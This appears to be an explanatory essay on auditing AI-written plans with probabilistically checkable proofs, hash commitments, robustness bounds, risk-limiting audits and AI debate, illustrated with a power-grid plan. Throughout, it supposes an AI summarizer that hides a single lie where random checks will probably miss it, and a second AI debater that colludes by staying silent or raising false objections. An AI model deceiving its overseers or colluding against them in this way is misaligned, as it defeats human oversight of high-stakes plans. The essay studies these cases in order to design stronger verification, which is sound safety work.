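A PCP lets the dishonest party do the encoding, but the encoded proof must be fixed before the verifier chooses what to read. If the prover sees the queries first, it can always pass the linearity test by making up bits for f(x) and f(y) and giving their sum as f(x + y).

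*A Note on Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Arguments* (Kilian, 1992) solved this with a hash tree like the one that can lock in the claims in a summary. The prover computes the whole encoded proof but sends only the root of the tree. The verifier then chooses random positions and the prover opens the bits there, so the verifier never needs the full proof.

The computer scientist Silvio Micali later removed the need for the prover and verifier to exchange messages. In his version, the prover feeds the root into a hash function and uses the output as the verifier's random choices, so anyone can check the finished proof later. But a cheating prover can then change the encoding slightly and try again in private, like a developer who secretly repeats the draw until it misses the lie. If a false proof passes one time in a million, a computer can probably find a passing version quickly. Designers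 therefore make the error far smaller, for example 1 in 2^100. This is practical because 100 runs of a PCP verifier with an error of 1/2 take only five times as much work as 20 runs. An auditor who can check only 20 of 200 claims has no similar way to make the error tiny.

These methods led to proof systems that people now use. *How to Avoid Debate* traces these systems to Kilian and Micali, and *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* mentions blockchains as a notable use. Most practical systems use a variant in which the prover sends several long messages and the verifier reads a few bits of each. Systems that rely on hashes are sound only against provers that cannot break the hash function, whereas the original PCP guarantee holds against any prover.

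### Why a longer summary is not a PCP

The easiest way to imitate a PCP would be to have the summarizer state every claim in ten ways. The grid summary would then have 2,000 sentences. If the summarizer repeats its lie consistently, ten sentences are false, which is still 0.5%. Twenty random checks would include a false sentence 9.6% of the time, slightly less often than before. Repetition multiplies false and true sentences equally, so it doesn't spread the error the way the Hadamard code does.

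Rephrasing a question might still expose a summarizer that contradicts itself, but not one that tells the same lie every time. *How to Avoid Debate* also suggests asking people rephrased questions so that a few mistaken answers don't change a result.

A real Hadamard encoding of the summary wouldn't help either. Suppose the summarizer represents its 200 claims as 200 bits, with a 1 for each claim it says is true. It encodes a string of 200 ones, and the result passes every linearity test because it is a valid encoding. If only claim 137 is false, the correct string has a 0 in that position, and its encoding differs from the summarizer's in half of all places. But nobody has the correct string. To work out one random bit of its encoding, the auditor would have to check about 100 claims, which would include claim 137 half the time. Checking 100 random claims without the encoding gives the same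 50% chance of finding the lie.

The PCP verifier does better because it already has the equations, and a false statement conflicts with them whatever the prover writes. No such equation exists for claim 137, "the old control system can carry the full load", so someone has to look at a test report or measure the load. A PCP can show that a conclusion follows from stated facts, but not that the facts are true. The PCP theorem also doesn't hold in general for computations that consult an oracle, a source of answers such as human judgement whose inner workings nobody can inspect.

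To work as a PCP, a summary would need a formally defined statement and tests that tie every part of the encoding to that statement. English prose has neither, since "the plan is safe" has no agreed formal meaning and no equation connects a sentence about relays with one about repair crews. A PCP would also be a poor replacement for a summary, because a person who reads three of its bits learns nothing about the plan.

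### Schedules, budgets and code

Parts of a plan might still qualify if people can say exactly what would make them correct. Radhakrishnan and Sudan's examples of problems in NP include graph colouring, bin packing and the travelling salesman problem, and the grid plan has similar problems. The transformer schedule is a colouring problem, loading replacement parts onto a limited number of trucks is bin packing, and finding a short enough route for a repair crew is a travelling salesman problem. A budget can qualify if the requirement is that its items add up to the stated total and no contract exceeds a limit. For software, the statement might be that the control program never sends a disconnect command without an operator's confirmation, provided someone has formally defined "disconnect" and "confirmation" and there is a formal proof.

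The statement being proved has to be about the committed plan, such as "the file with this hash contains a schedule with no clashes". A proof that a valid transformer schedule exists would not show that the plan uses it. Using the hash also keeps the statement short, which matters because a verifier using a PCP doesn't have to read the whole proof but still has to read the statement.

A PCP would often be unnecessary. An ordinary program can check all 200 pairs of transformers almost instantly, with no chance of missing the clash. The same is true of most budgets. A PCP, or one of the practical systems descended from it, becomes worthwhile when the full check is too much work for the auditor's computer, as it might be for a grid simulation that takes a month to run. It could also help if the developer wants to keep the plan secret, since some of these systems prove a statement without revealing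 anything else.

As with a proof assistant, people still have to check what goes into the formal statement. If the AI system supplies the list of transformers that back each other up and leaves out one pair, a program will correctly find that the schedule satisfies every listed constraint, even if both transformers in that pair are off on the same night. The people approving the plan should write the requirements themselves where they can, and treat every input from the AI system as a claim to check.

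This could still free up much of the auditor's time. If programs could fully settle 120 of the 200 claims, the auditor could use all 20 checks on the other 80. The summarizer would presumably put its lie among those 80, but the auditor's chance of drawing it would rise from 10% to 25%.

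## When a few checks are enough

Many of the power-grid summary's 200 claims depend on an oracle, such as an engineer's judgement of whether the old control system can carry the full load, so a PCP cannot settle them. A few random checks can still give a strong guarantee about some conclusions that depend on an oracle's answers, but usually only if a few wrong answers would not change the conclusion.

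### Proofs that have to consult an oracle

A theorem about proofs relativizes if it remains true when the prover and the verifier can both consult the same oracle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the PCP theorem does not relativize. IP = PSPACE, which shows that a weak verifier can check enormous computations by questioning one untrusted prover, does not relativize either. The usual proofs of both theorems rewrite each small step of a computation as algebra, and nobody can rewrite an engineer's opinion that way.

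*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no cleverer method can fill this gap in general. In the random oracle model (ROM), everyone can query a function whose answers are random. The paper shows that computations using such an oracle have no general system of short proofs that a verifier can check quickly, even if the verifier can ask questions over several rounds or needs protection only against cheats with limited computing power. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* cites related negative results going back to 1988.

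Suppose a computation asks an oracle 200 yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yes answers is odd. Changing any one answer changes the result. If the answers are independent, knowing 199 of them reveals nothing about the last, so the verifier has to ask all 200 questions. A rule that approves the grid plan only if all 200 claims are true is nearly as sensitive to a single answer, because once 199 claims are found true, the decision depends entirely on the last.

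This rules out a method that works for every computation, but some computations are easier to check. *How to Avoid Debate*, by Chen, Kalai and Xi, identifies one exception, oracles whose answers all lie on a low-degree polynomial (roughly, a curve with few bends). Two different curves of this kind can meet at only a few points, so if a prover commits to a whole curve of answers and it is wrong anywhere, it is wrong almost everywhere. Comparing it with the oracle at one random point will almost certainly reveal the error. A database can be extended into this form, but it is hard to see how human judgement could be, since the auditor would have to ask the engineer questions that lie between "can the old system carry the full load?" and "do the new relays fit?"

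### Conclusions that tolerate wrong answers

The other exception, which is more relevant to plans, is when the conclusion is ε-robust, meaning that it stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers it depends on are wrong. If a prover reports a false conclusion along with a full list of oracle answers that leads to it, more than a fraction ε of those answers must be wrong. With fewer errors, the list would still lead to the correct conclusion, so the prover can no longer support a false conclusion by falsifying just one answer.

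If the verifier checks q answers, each drawn independently at random, the chance of missing every wrong one is at most

(1 − ε)^q

For a 95% chance of catching a false conclusion, the verifier needs 29 checks if ε is 0.1 and 299 if it is 0.01. The rule of three again gives about 3/ε checks, but ε is now the lowest failure rate the cheat can achieve, rather than a guess about how often mistakes happen.

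The table compares these figures with the number of checks needed for a list of 200 answers if the verifier never draws the same answer twice.

| Share of wrong answers the conclusion tolerates | Independent checks for a 95% chance | Checks among 200 answers, without repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 9 |
| 10% | 29 | 26 |
| 1% | 299 | 126 |
| None | 598 | 190 |

If a conclusion still holds when 1% of 200 answers are wrong, a dishonest summarizer must falsify at least three answers to change it. Three false answers are much easier to detect than one, but an auditor must still check well over half the list to reliably find at least one of them.

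### Checking the reasoning as well as the answers

Checking answers would not be enough by itself, because the prover could list 200 correct answers and then report a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. The simplest protocol for robust conclusions in *How to Avoid Debate* deals with both wrong answers and unsupported conclusions.

1. The prover runs the whole computation, records every question to the oracle and every answer, and commits to the list with a hash tree.
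2. It uses Kilian's method to prove that the committed list leads to the claimed conclusion. In other words, a computation that received these answers would ask exactly these questions and end with this result.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε positions in the list at random. The prover opens them, and the verifier puts those questions to the oracle.

The second step treats the answers as fixed data, whether or not they are true, so it doesn't need the oracle and ordinary proof methods work again. The third step tests whether the answers are true. If the conclusion is false, 2/ε checks miss every wrong answer at most 13.5% of the time, and 3/ε checks lower that bound to 5%.

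Chen and colleagues also give versions that don't rely on hashes and hold against any prover, however powerful. The verifier in these versions checks only a few entries in the list and is likely to reject the list if it is far from every list that would support the conclusion. A list with a few errors might pass, but robustness makes those errors harmless. However, the verifier doesn't have the list and must ask the prover for each entry it checks. A dishonest prover could substitute an easier question, such as whether the old system can carry the load in April instead of July, and answer that one truthfully. The verifier therefore also requires a proof that the question in that entry would have come up in the computation.

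Making a few checks sufficient is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers. For example, a planner might first ask whether the old system can carry the full load. If it can, the planner asks how quickly operators can switch back. If not, it asks which customers to disconnect. Chen and colleagues sort the questions into levels, so each depends only on answers from lower levels. The verifier starts at the conclusion and works backward, checking at each level that the questions it sampled follow from the answers below.

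Even when a few wrong answers at one level can't change the conclusion, they might change which questions are asked at the next. A dishonest prover could then choose among several sets of questions after learning which entries the verifier will check. To prevent this, the prover has to send a checksum for each level at the start. A checksum is a code calculated from the list, and here it differs between any two lists that are both close to the correct one, so the prover cannot switch from one to the other. With d levels, the number of questions to the oracle grows roughly in proportion to d/ε instead of 1/ε. The protocol with the hash tree avoids this increase.

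Long plans may also be less robust than they look. The definition counts an answer as wrong only if it is wrong for the question asked. Suppose the planner wrongly records that the old system can carry the full load, asks 50 sensible questions about switching back to it, and receives 50 correct answers. Only one of the 51 answers is wrong, but the other 50 describe a plan that cannot work. A computation like this is robust only if a later step makes up for the early error.

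### An experiment with handwritten digits

In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai, Rothblum and Xi build a working version of such a protocol, with rewinding in place of hash commitments, and test it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their oracle is a small image classifier that takes only six pixels of an image as input and identifies the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. The computation runs the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image, checks each time whether it outputs a particular digit, and returns whether it did so for a majority of the sets.

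The full computation ranged from 256 questions to about 67 million (2^26), but the median number the verifier had to ask stayed between 74 and 80. That number hardly changed because the median robustness, the share of answers that could be wrong without affecting the result, was between 30% and 32% at every size. The researchers required the chance of accepting a false result to be below one in a trillion, so the verifier asked more questions than most audits would need. At this level of robustness, eight or nine questions would give a 95% chance of catching a false result.

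The savings in computing time were smaller. The verifier was slower than running the computation until there were about seven million questions. At the largest sizes, the prover took about 60 times as long as running the computation. But in this experiment, asking the oracle a question only meant looking up a stored answer. If each answer came from a human expert, the number of questions would matter much more than the computing time.

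The experiment is good evidence that the protocol runs and that the work it requires matches the prediction, but it provides little evidence about plans. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many answers. They also selected 50 images for which the smallest computation was already fairly robust. The reported runs used honest provers, so only the mathematics supports the guarantee against cheating. Most importantly for the grid plan, the 67 million answers were all votes on the same question. The plan's claims about relays, batteries and repair crews address different questions, so 199 true claims do not make up for a false one about whether the power stays on.

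### Backups in a plan

If the grid summary contains even one critical claim, the decision to approve the plan is not robust at any useful ε. One wrong answer in 200 is 0.5%, so any ε below that allows none. In that case, the theorem adds nothing to the 10% chance that 20 random checks will catch a single false claim.

Backups can remove critical claims. Suppose the plan uses 200 emergency generators to keep the region supplied, any 160 of them would be enough, and the summary includes a separate claim that each one works. The plan now fails only if at least 41 of those claims are false, and 20 random checks include at least one false claim about 99% of the time. This assumes the generators are independent. If they all get their fuel from the same depot, the claim that the depot has enough fuel is critical, and a lie about it is as hard to find as before.

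Backups help much less if each one protects only one part of the plan. Suppose each of the 200 claims describes something essential to the plan, and the planner adds two independent backups for each. The summary now has 600 claims, and no single one is critical. But the summarizer can still make the plan fail by lying about one original item and both its backups. Twenty random checks include at least one of these three lies only 9.7% of the time, slightly less than the original 10%. Even 60 checks would include one only 27% of the time.

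Backups protect much better against accidents than against a lying summarizer. Independent components rarely all fail at once, but a summarizer can choose three false claims that together ruin the plan. Redundancy makes a conclusion as robust as the theorem requires only if the smallest set of false claims that would ruin the plan is a large share of the list.

*How to Avoid Debate* suggests making a task robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, but this has a similar limit. Suppose an AI system reports how each of five engineers would judge each of the 200 claims. To make claim 137 pass, it has to falsify only three of the 1,000 answers, and the auditor would have to check about 630 of them for a 95% chance of drawing one of the three. The majority rule helps when an engineer makes an occasional careless mistake, but it doesn't force a cheating system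 to spread errors over the whole list. The paper leaves open how to model redundancy precisely and which real oversight tasks are robust enough for its protocols.

### Who certifies the robustness

The auditor has to know ε, or at least a safe lower limit for it, before choosing the number of checks. A summarizer that supplies this figure can call a fragile plan robust. The statement that the grid can lose any 40 generators is then a critical claim, and the auditor should always check it.

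Testing for robustness by trial and error has the same problem as the spot check. An auditor could pick a random claim, suppose that it is false, and ask whether the plan would still work. If only one of the summary's 200 claims is critical, 20 such trials would find it only 10% of the time. In the digit experiment, the researchers could calculate ε exactly because they had already computed the classifier's answers, but an auditor who had all 200 correct answers would have no reason to sample.

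If someone wrote down which parts depend on which, a program could calculate the smallest number of failures that would defeat a plan. That number would be too high if the description left out a shared dependency such as the fuel depot. People who know the region's power grid would have to write or check the description, at least for the most important systems. This could still be a good use of their time, because the same description might work for several plans.

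Elections avoid much of this difficulty, because the reported result shows how many errors a cheat would need. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) explains a way to check election results that uses this fact. Officials first set a risk limit, the largest acceptable chance that the audit will leave a wrong outcome in place. They then examine randomly chosen paper ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it never is, they eventually count every ballot by hand.

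Suppose two candidates received 100,000 votes between them, and the reported winner is ahead by 2,000. Misreading one ballot can change the margin by at most two votes, so the reported result can be wrong only if the machines misread at least 1,000 ballots. That is 1% of the total, and comparing 299 random ballots with the machine's record of each would have a 95% chance of finding at least one misread ballot. If the reported margin were only 20 votes, ten misread ballots could be enough to change the result, and a 95% chance of finding one would require about 26,000 comparisons. Real risk-limiting audits use somewhat different calculations, partly because they have to allow for a few innocent errors.

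Someone who rigs the machines cannot get around this by reporting a different margin. A larger margin requires miscounting more ballots, which makes the fraud easier to find, and a smaller one makes officials check more ballots. The audit works only if the paper ballots are complete and unaltered. The grid summary has no equivalent of a margin. "The plan is safe" could describe a plan that would still be safe if 40 claims were false, or one that would be unsafe if a single claim were false.

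### A second AI that points to the lie

If a plan isn't robust, the auditor needs a way to find the false claim other than random sampling. A second AI system could read the whole plan and point out the lie. In the form of debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues studied, one AI writes out every step of its work, another points to a step it says is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. In another version, the first AI describes the state of the computation at the halfway point, and the second chooses the half that contains the error. They repeat this on the chosen half until one step is left, which would take about eight rounds for 200 steps.

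If people always give the same answer to the same question, the number of human judgements stays constant however long the work is. This requires no robustness, because the second AI searches for the false claim. For the grid summary, it might point to claim 137 and to the appendix that contradicts it. An auditor who recognises a false claim 70% of the time would then catch the lie 70% of the time with one check, compared with 7% for 20 random checks. A false accusation would waste only one check.

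Because human answers vary, however, the method again needs a condition much like robustness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The AI predicts that three quarters of people would call a study flawed. If the other AI disputes this, the verifier asks several human raters and compares their answers with the prediction. Small errors in many such predictions could add up to a wrong conclusion. The method therefore assumes that a small shift in the probability of every answer shifts the probability of the final result by at most K times as much. The number of human judgements needed grows with K². If a plan works only when all 200 judgements come out favourably, K could be about 200 and K² would be 40,000, so it would be easier to ask about every step.

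Debate also assumes that one of the two AI systems is truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* adds that they must have equal abilities and the right incentives. It attributes the hope for truthfulness to the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win even against a much more powerful dishonest one, but their proof doesn't ensure that either debater is honest. If both systems are copies of the same model and that model favours the plan, the second copy could say nothing or object to a claim it knows is true. An auditor who is unsure about the second AI could let it choose one check and draw the other 19 at random from the whole list. Those 19 would still have a 9.5% chance of including the lie, even if the second AI didn't help.

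Even an honest debater may be unable to find the flaw. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument that an honest one would need exponentially long to refute. Their theorems avoid the problem by requiring a written record that people could check in full, given enough time. The method therefore works better for a plan that is too long to check than for one that is too hard to understand. If the grid plan depends on a simulation with thousands of interacting steps, the second AI might have good reason to think the region will lose power but be unable to name the faulty step. It could then give the auditor only a general warning, and a dishonest AI could give the same warning about a safe plan.
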